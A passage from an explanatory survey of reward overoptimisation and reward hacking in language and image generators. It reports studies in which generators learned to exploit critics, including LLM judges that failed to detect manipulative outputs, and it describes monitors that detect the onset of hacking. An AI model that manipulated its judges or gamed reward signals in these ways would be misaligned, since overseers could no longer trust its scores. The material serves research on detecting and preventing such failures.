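The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ the peak would be at a $d$ of about 8,100, so a value of $\beta$ from one formula can't be used in the other. With $\beta=0.383$ the peak is at 5 again, and the score returns to zero at 13.6. Gao and colleagues add that a given KL divergence represents much less optimisation in reinforcement learning than in best-of-$n$ selection, which makes it a poor measure for comparing the two.

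The formulas were found by trial and error, which would normally be a reason to distrust them. But the best-of-$n$ formula was chosen using data only up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

Larger critics had a smaller $\beta$, so the generator could train for longer before the gold score fell. Training critics on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even large critics did little better than chance. Generator size mattered less than one might expect, and generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't raise the curve of gold score against KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their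 training settings.

Their formula can also be used to estimate how much retraining the critic raises the gold score. If the developers split the same distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new critic for each, the final gold score is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single critic. In the example that peaks at 5, retraining once, halfway through, raises the score from 1.92 to 3.24. The estimate assumes that every critic has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

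The same curve appears in direct alignment methods, which train the generator on recorded preferences without a separate critic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's comparisons as the gold score for these methods and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data don't show that the formula's logarithm is needed.

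Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, critics of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. The logarithm makes data a weak lever. Where the data is what limits the gain, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by about 12%. It also justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and a developer who allows much more than that risks overoptimisation.

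All these curves describe generators that gradually shift toward outputs the critic misjudges. Gao and colleagues also considered generators that manipulate their critic. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### Critics that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with LLM judges as critics. The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer from 0 to 9. The critics were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 of those scores.

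Liu and colleagues compared non-reasoning critics, which return a score immediately, with reasoning critics, which write out an analysis first. Because reasoning takes more computing time, they trained the reasoning critics only up to 8 billion parameters. These critics first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(\text{error})^2/81$, so a critic that was three points off still got 0.89. The second stage mainly fixed malformed outputs, which had made up 5% to 10% of the total.

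The next test was the one developers usually run, which measures a critic's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of examples, in this case 738. Agreement was scored with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The non-reasoning critic, with 14 billion parameters (14B), scored 0.878, while the 4B and 8B reasoning critics scored 0.859 and 0.893. Based on these scores, a developer would have little reason to spend the extra compute on reasoning.

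Three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained on the critics' scores for up to 1,200 steps. With a non-reasoning critic, all three ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the critic's maximum score of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. With larger critics, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even when the critic had 14 billion parameters.

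Two common remedies did not prevent reward hacking. In one test, the gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14B critic used the rubrics both in training and when scoring the generators. Its agreement with the gold judge rose to 0.897, but the generators still hacked it. In another test, Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the same critic and one of the generators, and the gold score fell at all four strengths.

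With the 4B and 8B reasoning critics, the gold scores instead rose along with the critics' scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. One generator trained with these critics, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, also did well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with different prompts on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent. On creative writing, where the opponent was Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won about 90% of the comparisons, placing it between Gemini 2.5 (85%) and OpenAI's o3 (92%).

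Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 of this generator's outputs and found that they consistently manipulated the judges instead of doing the task. The gold judge's instructions had warned about such outputs from the start, but the judge still failed to catch them after the researchers strengthened the warnings several times.

The other two generators did worse on Arena-Hard, and the Llama generator won only 39% against OpenAI's o3-mini on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. But another Llama generator, trained with an 8B reasoning critic that compares answers in pairs, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the technical prompts, and its outputs were also manipulative.

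### A good test score and a bad training run

Liu and colleagues also varied how the critics learned to reason. Some trained only by reinforcement learning and never saw the gold judge's reasoning. Others learned from shorter versions of that reasoning, which gpt-oss-120b produced at lower effort settings. The table lists each critic's agreement with the gold judge and how the gold score changed when generators trained on that critic.

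| Critic | Agreement | Gold score during generator training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Hacked in the same way |
| 4B, learned the gold judge's full reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, learned the gold judge's full reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |
| 8B, learned medium-length reasoning | 0.860 | Better than with short reasoning, but lower than with full |
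| 8B, learned short reasoning | 0.799 | Hacked more severely |
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | 0.851 | Hacked |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Hacked |

Three critics have an agreement of about 0.86, but training generators on them led to three different outcomes. Generators hacked the critic with the highest agreement in the table.

One reason is that the answers in the fixed test come from other language models, none of which had trained against the critic. As with the epigraph flaw, the answers that the critic overrates most may be too rare to show up among 738 examples.

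Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that critics with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation about equally well, whether they got there through a larger model or more data. But those critics were all of one kind, and the relationship did not hold when Liu and colleagues compared critics that reach their scores in different ways.

### When the gold judge is a model

The gap between a critic's score and an answer's real quality has two parts:

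$$\text{critic} - \text{quality} = (\text{critic} - \text{gold}) + (\text{gold} - \text{quality})$$

The design measures the gap between the critic and the gold judge, but not the gap between the gold judge and careful readers. Suppose a critic gives a generator's answers an average of 8.9, the gold judge gives them 8.5, and careful readers would give them 2. The experiment would measure an error of 0.4 and miss the other 6.5. The second gap is usually small when people supply the gold scores, although people can misjudge too. Gao and colleagues listed this unmeasured gap as the main limitation of their method.

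Liu and colleagues conclude that a critic benefits from learning the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, because only critics that learned both led to generators with high gold scores. But a critic that copies the gold judge's reasoning closely may also copy its weaknesses, and a generator that learns to exploit the copy can then exploit the original. The results also fit this explanation, in which the gold judge can detect the failures of non-reasoning critics but not those of reasoning critics. Human ratings of the generators trained on every critic would help separate the two explanations, but the study has none.

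Reading the outputs exposed the problem, and the second judge offered little protection against it. Arena-Hard used different prompts, a different judge and a different form of comparison, but GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share weaknesses. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool.

### Planting a known flaw

Researchers can also build the flaw into the critic, so they know in advance what the generator might exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a test environment called CHERRL. One LLM judge scores an answer against a rubric, which gives the clean score. A second judge adds 0.5 if it finds a single irrelevant feature. The generator trains on the total, and the researchers record the two parts separately.

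Wang and colleagues planted four features, one at a time: particular words, a fixed layout, phrases that wish the reader well, and self-praise. The generator, a 4B Qwen3 model, trained on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. It learned to exploit the planted feature in six of the eight runs. In the other two (well-wishing in the instruction task and layout in the health task), they suspect the feature was too rare for the generator to discover in the time available.

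They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the bonus had opened a clear gap between the total and clean scores and the feature was also common among the highest-scoring answers. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of them and used the most frequent result.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
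| Health | Well-wishing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers before any hacking began. If 10% of good answers contain it and 20% of bad ones do, the ratio is (0.1/0.9) ÷ (0.2/0.8), or 0.44. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both.

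Generators exploited features that often came with good answers early, because training that reinforced the good answers also reinforced the features. Self-praise came mostly with bad answers, so the clean score suppressed it for a long time. The pattern isn't precise with only one run per setting (the feature with the highest ratio had the third-earliest start), but it held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. If the pattern is general, the flaws that generators find first are also the hardest to notice, because exploiting them looks like improvement at first.

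Once hacking had started, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the fixed layout. When Wang and colleagues asked the generator to use each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time, so a flaw can be slow to exploit because the generator has trouble producing the feature.

The generators were tested on separate benchmarks to measure the effect of the hacking. On the instruction-following benchmark, the untrained generator scored 31.7. Training on the clean score raised this to 33.3, while training on a score with a planted flaw lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3. On the health benchmark, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, and the flawed runs ended between 36.1 and 44.4.

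Arena-Hard again gave a different result. The generator that had learned self-praise in the instruction task scored 10.5, and the cleanly trained one scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generator's learned habits happened to suit the benchmark's LLM judge. A developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have preferred the self-praising generator, which was 9.6 points worse at following instructions.

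They also tested whether a monitor can find the start of hacking from the training logs, without the clean score. Their best monitor was an LLM agent that could compare outputs from different stages of training and run its own calculations. Its estimates for the six runs were off by 120 steps in total, and 82 of those came from the layout run, where hacking emerged gradually. Simpler monitors that examined each sampled step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, even when they could see the scores. A friendly closing line looks normal in a single answer, and the problem is only visible when nearly every answer has one and earlier answers did not.

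Planted flaws are easier to study than natural ones. Each run had a single flaw, which was a fixed bonus for a feature that a judge could detect. The clean score also comes from an LLM judge, so "clean" only means that nobody added a flaw to that judge on purpose.

### Three outside judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) look for natural flaws and use a panel instead of a single gold judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A judge decided whether each answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The panel consisted of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It took no part in training and applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

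They trained the generator separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge. On answers from the untrained generator, the strong judge's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge's matched on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Mahmoud and colleagues then measured what the generator was learning. Every 25 steps they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected:

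$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects 8 of that 20, the rate of wrong credits is 40%. The true rate is probably higher, because criteria that only one or two panel members reject don't count.

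| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge had wrongly credited about 10% of all the medical criteria in the fixed test. By the end of training, about two thirds of its new credits were wrong. These figures have different denominators, but the second reflects what the generator was learning to do. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine with the weak judge.

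In this study the fixed test ranked the two judges correctly, but they were at least nine percentage points apart. Most of the critics that Liu and colleagues compared were much closer together. A fixed test can probably rule out a bad critic, but it is a poor way to choose between critics that all do well on it.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, was a further check. When the generator was trained against the weak judge, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score was still rising at the end of training with the strong judge.

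Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, then grouped the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them, such as the name of a drug without its dose. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, in almost the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. Generators apparently produced more answers that triggered the existing kinds of error rather than finding new ones.

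### Flaws in the rubric itself

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel members to compare the generator's answers from before and after training with the strong judge, both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of the medical questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained generator on 78.4%.

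On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and the overall rating by 1.02. Overall quality dropped more than twice as much with the weak judge, so a better judge helped. Still, the panel without a rubric did not prefer the trained generator in any of the four runs.

The likely cause is the balance of the rubrics. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on errors or things it should avoid. Listing the facts a good answer mentions is easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers got longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues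 call the link to rubric balance a correlation, since they did not train on rubrics with a different balance.

No people compared the answers, so the evidence that they got worse also comes from models. The panel agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but that does not validate its overall preferences. Researchers usually find that LLM judges favour long answers, but this panel preferred the shorter ones, so the finding is harder to dismiss as panel bias.

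Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the generator's own prompt, have it write ten answers, and calculate the average log-probability per token of those answers with the rubric in the prompt ($\ell_{\text{with}}$) and without it ($\ell_{\text{without}}$). The signal is

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

averaged over 300 questions. It is normally negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more the generator already writes what it would write if it could see the rubric. In all four runs the signal followed the panel's rubric score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint every time, so it never gave a reason to stop.

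The signal can show that the generator has stopped learning from a weak judge, but not that the rubric is wrong. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel, which didn't use the rubric, rated the trained generator's answers worse than the untrained generator's. The evidence also comes from one training run per setting, so we don't know how much the results vary between runs.

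Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to errors, adding criteria that penalise specific faults, or updating the rubrics as the generator changes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes an easier change, leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each step so that the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins, and presents this as an addition to such methods. To measure hacking, *Rubric Dropout* has the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family score the same answers every 20 steps, though it acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

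## Image generators trained on human-preference scores

Developers also train image generators against frozen critics. These critics learn from pairs of generated pictures to predict which one a person would choose for a given prompt, whereas a GAN's discriminator learns to recognise real photographs. Generators trained on the critics' scores tend to drift towards vivid, polished pictures that follow the prompt less closely and often contain malformed objects.

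### How image critics work

The most common scorer design starts from CLIP, which has one network for pictures and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. CLIP is trained to make a picture's list similar to its caption's list, so the similarity of two lists measures how well a picture matches a text. PickScore and the second version of HPS fine-tune CLIP on people's choices between generated pictures, using the Bradley–Terry loss. ImageReward does much the same with BLIP, another model that links pictures and text.

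A simpler critic, the aesthetic predictor, feeds CLIP's embedding of an image into a small network that estimates how attractive people would find the image. It does not use the prompt.

Newer critics use vision-language models. Some developers fine-tune the model to return a single number, as with HPSv3. Others ask it a yes-or-no question about the picture and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score. Object detectors such as Grounding DINO are narrower critics, which give a high score when they find the objects named in the prompt.

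Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, compared how often such critics pick the same picture as people do. Guessing would score 50%.

| Critic | Starting model | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadjusted | – | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 83.3% | 65.3% |
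| HPSv3 | Multimodal language model | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Every critic does worse on the HPDv3 test, which includes pictures from more recent generators. HPSv3 loses the least, but it was trained on data from the same collection. On a third test, which none of the critics trained on, Kao and colleagues found that learned critics of all these types agreed with people only 53% to 60% of the time. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, yet it beats unadjusted CLIP by about 11 points on both tests in the table. Looks apparently account for a large part of people's choices in these data sets, so a critic can predict many of them without checking whether the picture matches the prompt.

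### Two ways to train on the score

One way to train an image generator on preference scores is to follow the critic's gradient, as in GAN training. Passing the gradient through every denoising step of a diffusion model takes a lot of memory, so Ba and colleagues passed it through only the last two steps.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores of finished pictures. In the version used by Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, the generator makes 24 pictures for each prompt. Each picture gets a weight $r$ between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 if its score equals the average for that prompt. At each denoising step the generator predicts how to change the noisy picture. If $v_{\text{old}}$ is its prediction before the update and $v_{\text{target}}$ is the one that would lead to the finished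 picture, then the loss for that picture alone is lowest at

$$v = v_{\text{old}} + (2r-1)\,(v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

A picture that scores one standard deviation above its group's average gets a weight of 0.6, which moves the prediction 20% of the way towards that picture. A picture one standard deviation below the average gets a weight of 0.4, which moves the prediction away from it by the same amount.

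Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues suggested in 2024 that gradient methods are easier to hack because they have direct access to the critic's gradient, according to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026). A rough calculation makes this plausible. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. For a small change of fixed size, following the gradient raises the score about 887 times (the square root of 786,432) as much as a typical random change, and about 450 times as much as the best of 24 random changes. Gradient methods can therefore find faint patterns that raise the score but mean nothing to a viewer, and that sampling would almost never produce.

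The calculation exaggerates the difference because training changes the generator's weights rather than individual pixels, and the pictures it makes for one prompt differ in meaningful ways, such as composition and colour, rather than at random.

Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent hacking. Hong, Yang, Kao and Ban and their colleagues all used it, and all found generators hacking their critics. Ba and colleagues followed the gradient instead, and the HPS score in their CLIP-only run had fallen by 2.6% at step 300. Hong's and Yang's reinforcement learning runs lasted about 1,000 steps before they clearly broke down. That fits the hypothesis, but the groups used different generators, critics and step sizes. None of the five trained the same generator against the same critic with both methods, a comparison that could settle the question.

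### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small open generator with a billion parameters, four times from the same starting point and on the same prompts. The first run used HPS as its reward and the second used Grounding DINO. The third used ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, and the fourth used HPS and Grounding DINO together. They planned about 3,000 steps for each run. Throughout training, they also scored the pictures with critics that were not part of that run's reward.

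Each generator trained on a single reward improved on that reward. Those trained on Grounding DINO or ORM scored lower on HPS, on the aesthetic predictor and on DeQA, which rates image quality. The generator trained on HPS scored higher on HPS and the aesthetic predictor but lower on Grounding DINO and ORM. Scores from PickScore and two other general critics didn't rise consistently in any run. Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier, more moderate gains.

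The pictures changed to match the rewards. Training on HPS produced bright backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and the run's measurements collapsed soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector and ORM produced plain scenes with the named objects in the middle, since neither rewards anything else. Adding the detector to HPS did not remove the saturation, because the training kept favouring gains in HPS.

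Malformed objects appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, people with extra limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. Many critics were presumably trained on few such pictures, and a detector only checks whether a racket is present, not whether it is usable.

### Pairs with and without malformed objects

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures to test the critics directly. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but people had marked one as containing artifacts (visible faults such as distorted or duplicated objects) and the other as free of them. A critic got 1 point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

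| Critic | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

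Random guessing would get about 101 pairs right, usually within 14 either way. HPS got 108, which is within that range. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did worse than chance, so training an image generator on either could favour flawed pictures.

Grounding DINO and ORM fail differently, by giving both pictures the same score on more than 70% of the pairs. When their scores differed, they were right about three quarters of the time. A tied reward doesn't push training toward the clean picture.

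In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean picture 0.23 and the flawed one 0.29. ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.00, and Grounding DINO gave both 0.9. Training on any of these scores, or on a sum of them, would not have steered the generator towards the clean picture.

This explains why the detector and HPS together did not eliminate the artifacts, since neither provides much information about them. It also suggests that some of the damage isn't hacking in the narrow sense. A generator that learns to make brighter pictures may also distort objects, and the critic doesn't penalize the distortions, whether or not they raise the score.

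### A critic for artifacts

Hong and colleagues then made a critic, ArtifactReward, that only checks for artifacts. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open multimodal model, without changing its weights. The first version simply asked the model whether the picture contained any unrealistic artifacts. They tried this question on about 200 generated pictures labelled as clean or flawed. A language model then examined the mistakes and suggested better wording, and the procedure kept the versions of the question that fitted the labels best and repeated the process. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is

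$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. If "yes" gets 0.2 and "no" gets 0.6, the picture scores 0.75.

ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs (80%), with two ties. For the handbag and toaster, it gave the clean picture 0.79 and the flawed one 0.44. The 80% would be too high if any pictures used to tune the question also appear in the test pairs, so the training runs are better evidence.

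Hong and colleagues repeated the four runs with ArtifactReward as an additional reward, and did the same on a version of Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the results on WISE, a benchmark that rates pictures for realism, aesthetic quality and consistency with the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Training reward | Realism (1B) | Aesthetic (1B) | Realism (7B) | Aesthetic (7B) |
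|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector and ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

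Realism improved in every comparison, and consistency with the prompt improved in most cases. The aesthetic score fell whenever the rewards included HPS, and Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. The score did not fall when the detector was the only other reward.

Reward hacking did not always leave a generator less realistic than it was before training. The small generator gained realism from every reward, including HPS alone, although its pictures had obvious faults. The larger generator started out better, and training it on HPS alone raised its aesthetic score but lowered its realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and its consistency with the prompt. A flawed critic can evidently still improve a weak generator, though the harm is easier to see in a stronger one.

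WISE is scored by GPT-4o rather than by people, and LMM4LMM, the other benchmark that Hong and colleagues used, relies on two fine-tuned language models. ArtifactReward is also a multimodal model that judges realism, so part of the gain may be agreement between models with similar criteria. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the same pattern appeared across two generators and two benchmarks, but only human ratings of the trained generators could show how much of the gain viewers would notice.

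### A critic made from the generator

Yang and colleagues built a critic from the generator itself, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has about 8 billion parameters. They fed it finished images with a tiny amount of noise added, because it normally works on noisy input. They averaged the internal features from four of its 38 layers and trained a small network to turn them into a score, using the same data mixture as HPSv3 and the same kind of loss.

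DiT-Reward agreed with people 72.3% of the time on HPDv3 when only its small network was trained and the generator's weights were frozen. Training the whole model raised agreement to 77.6%, slightly above HPSv3's 76.9%. DiT-Reward can also score a picture in the generator's compressed form, before it is converted to pixels. This takes 54 milliseconds per picture, compared with 89 for HPSv3.

Researchers trained two fresh copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large by reinforcement learning, one on DiT-Reward and the other on HPSv3, with the same settings and KL penalty. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated each copy's images for 2,048 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

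| | Rating by GPT-5 | Rating by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Trained on HPSv3, average of steps 60 to 1,080 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Trained on DiT-Reward, average of steps 60 to 1,080 | 7.41 | 7.02 |

The DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 6-point gap predicts that people would choose the trained generator's picture over the untrained one's about 99.8% of the time. GPT-5's average rating of the same run was only 0.12 points higher than its rating of the untrained generator, and for HPSv3 it was lower. The DiT-Reward score also kept rising after the outside ratings had peaked, as in the overoptimisation curves for language models.

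Visible reward hacking began around step 1,020 in both runs. Faces and objects became rigid and front-facing, and the images gained details that weren't in the prompts. The images also converged on a few styles and followed the prompts less closely. The KL penalty didn't prevent this, though Yang and colleagues tried only one strength.

The two critics also led to different faults. HPSv3 pushed up colour and contrast until some shapes and colours became implausible. DiT-Reward kept the overall structure intact but produced muted colours and stray faces, and later in training its generator followed prompts less well than HPSv3's. Both critics learned from the same human choices, so the differences must come from their underlying models and those models' earlier training. Yang and colleagues think that a critic built on an image generator has a better sense of structure, while one built on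 a multimodal language model understands instructions better. Cleaner votes would therefore not remove every flaw.

### Adding up several critics

If critics have different faults, a sum of several should be harder to exploit than any one of them. Ba and colleagues tested this by training a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on four critics together and on each one alone. The critics were CLIP, HPS, and two of the more accurate preference models, ICT and HP. They measured joint progress as the share of pictures that beat the untrained generator's on all four scores.

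| Training method | Better on all four scores | Worse on all four scores |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HPS alone | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| HP alone | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum of all four (best of four weightings) | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Average of four generators, one per critic (equal weights) | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Ba and colleagues' method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

The generator trained on HPS alone beat the original's HPS score on 88% of pictures but its CLIP score on only 37%, a gap that an average score would hide. Summing all four critics did no better on the joint measure than using HP alone, so adding weak critics to a strong one can lose the strong one's advantage.

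Ba and colleagues blame the usual loss, which subtracts the weighted scores from the same constant for every prompt. Because a constant doesn't affect the gradient, this loss pushes every score upwards without limit. But prompts differ in how high a good picture can score. When Ba and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts, the range of ICT scores varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Suppose the best faithful picture of a plain white mug gets 0.25 from a critic, and a good picture of fireworks gets 0.35. If the loss keeps pushing the mug's score towards 0.35, the generator can reach it only by adding things that a plain white mug doesn't have.

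The method sets targets for each prompt before training. The generator makes 50 pictures for the prompt, and the critics score them. The targets are the pictures that no other picture beats, where beating a picture means scoring at least as high from every critic and higher from at least one. If three pictures have the scores (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.6) from two critics, the second beats the third, so the first two are the targets. Training then moves the scores of weaker pictures towards the targets with as little total movement as possible, much as in the earth mover's distance, and the push fades as a picture's scores reach them.

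The method also uses GPT-4o to check the pictures at fixed intervals for early signs of collapse. If GPT-4o finds any, the method drops the weak critic responsible and goes back to an earlier version of the generator. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. The method dropped CLIP and HPS, and training continued on ICT and HP, with new targets drawn from the generator's latest pictures.

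Ten annotators compared the results on 300 prompts. They preferred this generator to the untrained one 76% of the time, to the one trained on a weighted sum 80% of the time, and to the one trained on HP alone 61% of the time. The smaller margin over HP alone again suggests that choosing a good critic mattered at least as much as how the critics were combined. Even the best method improved all four scores on only about one picture in six. The ranking of the critics is also open to question, because one of the two data sets on which ICT and HP reached 88% accuracy came from the same group's earlier work.

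### Replacing one score with a checklist

A single score allows an image's visual appeal to make up for a missing object. Kao and colleagues give an example from a generator trained for 500 steps on HPSv3. The prompt asked only for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. The generator added a person, and HPSv3 still scored the picture highly.

Kao and colleagues' alternative is a checklist learned from just 256 pairs of pictures with recorded human choices. A multimodal model generates possible reasons for each choice and turns them into general rules. Another model then gives the probability that each picture meets each rule, and logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the choices, with a penalty that drives the less useful weights to zero. The procedure then writes new rules for the pairs that the checklist still gets wrong, and repeats. Kao and colleagues kept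 only rules with positive weights, because a negative weight would mean that satisfying a rule lowers the score.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using the checklist, scored by an 8-billion-parameter model, and compared the checklist with HPSv3 on two benchmarks of how well images follow prompts. These are the overall scores on short prompts.

| Training reward | TIIF | UniGenBench++ |
|---|---|---|
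| None (untrained) | 65.3 | 61.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 58.8 |
| Checklist learned from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 62.7 |

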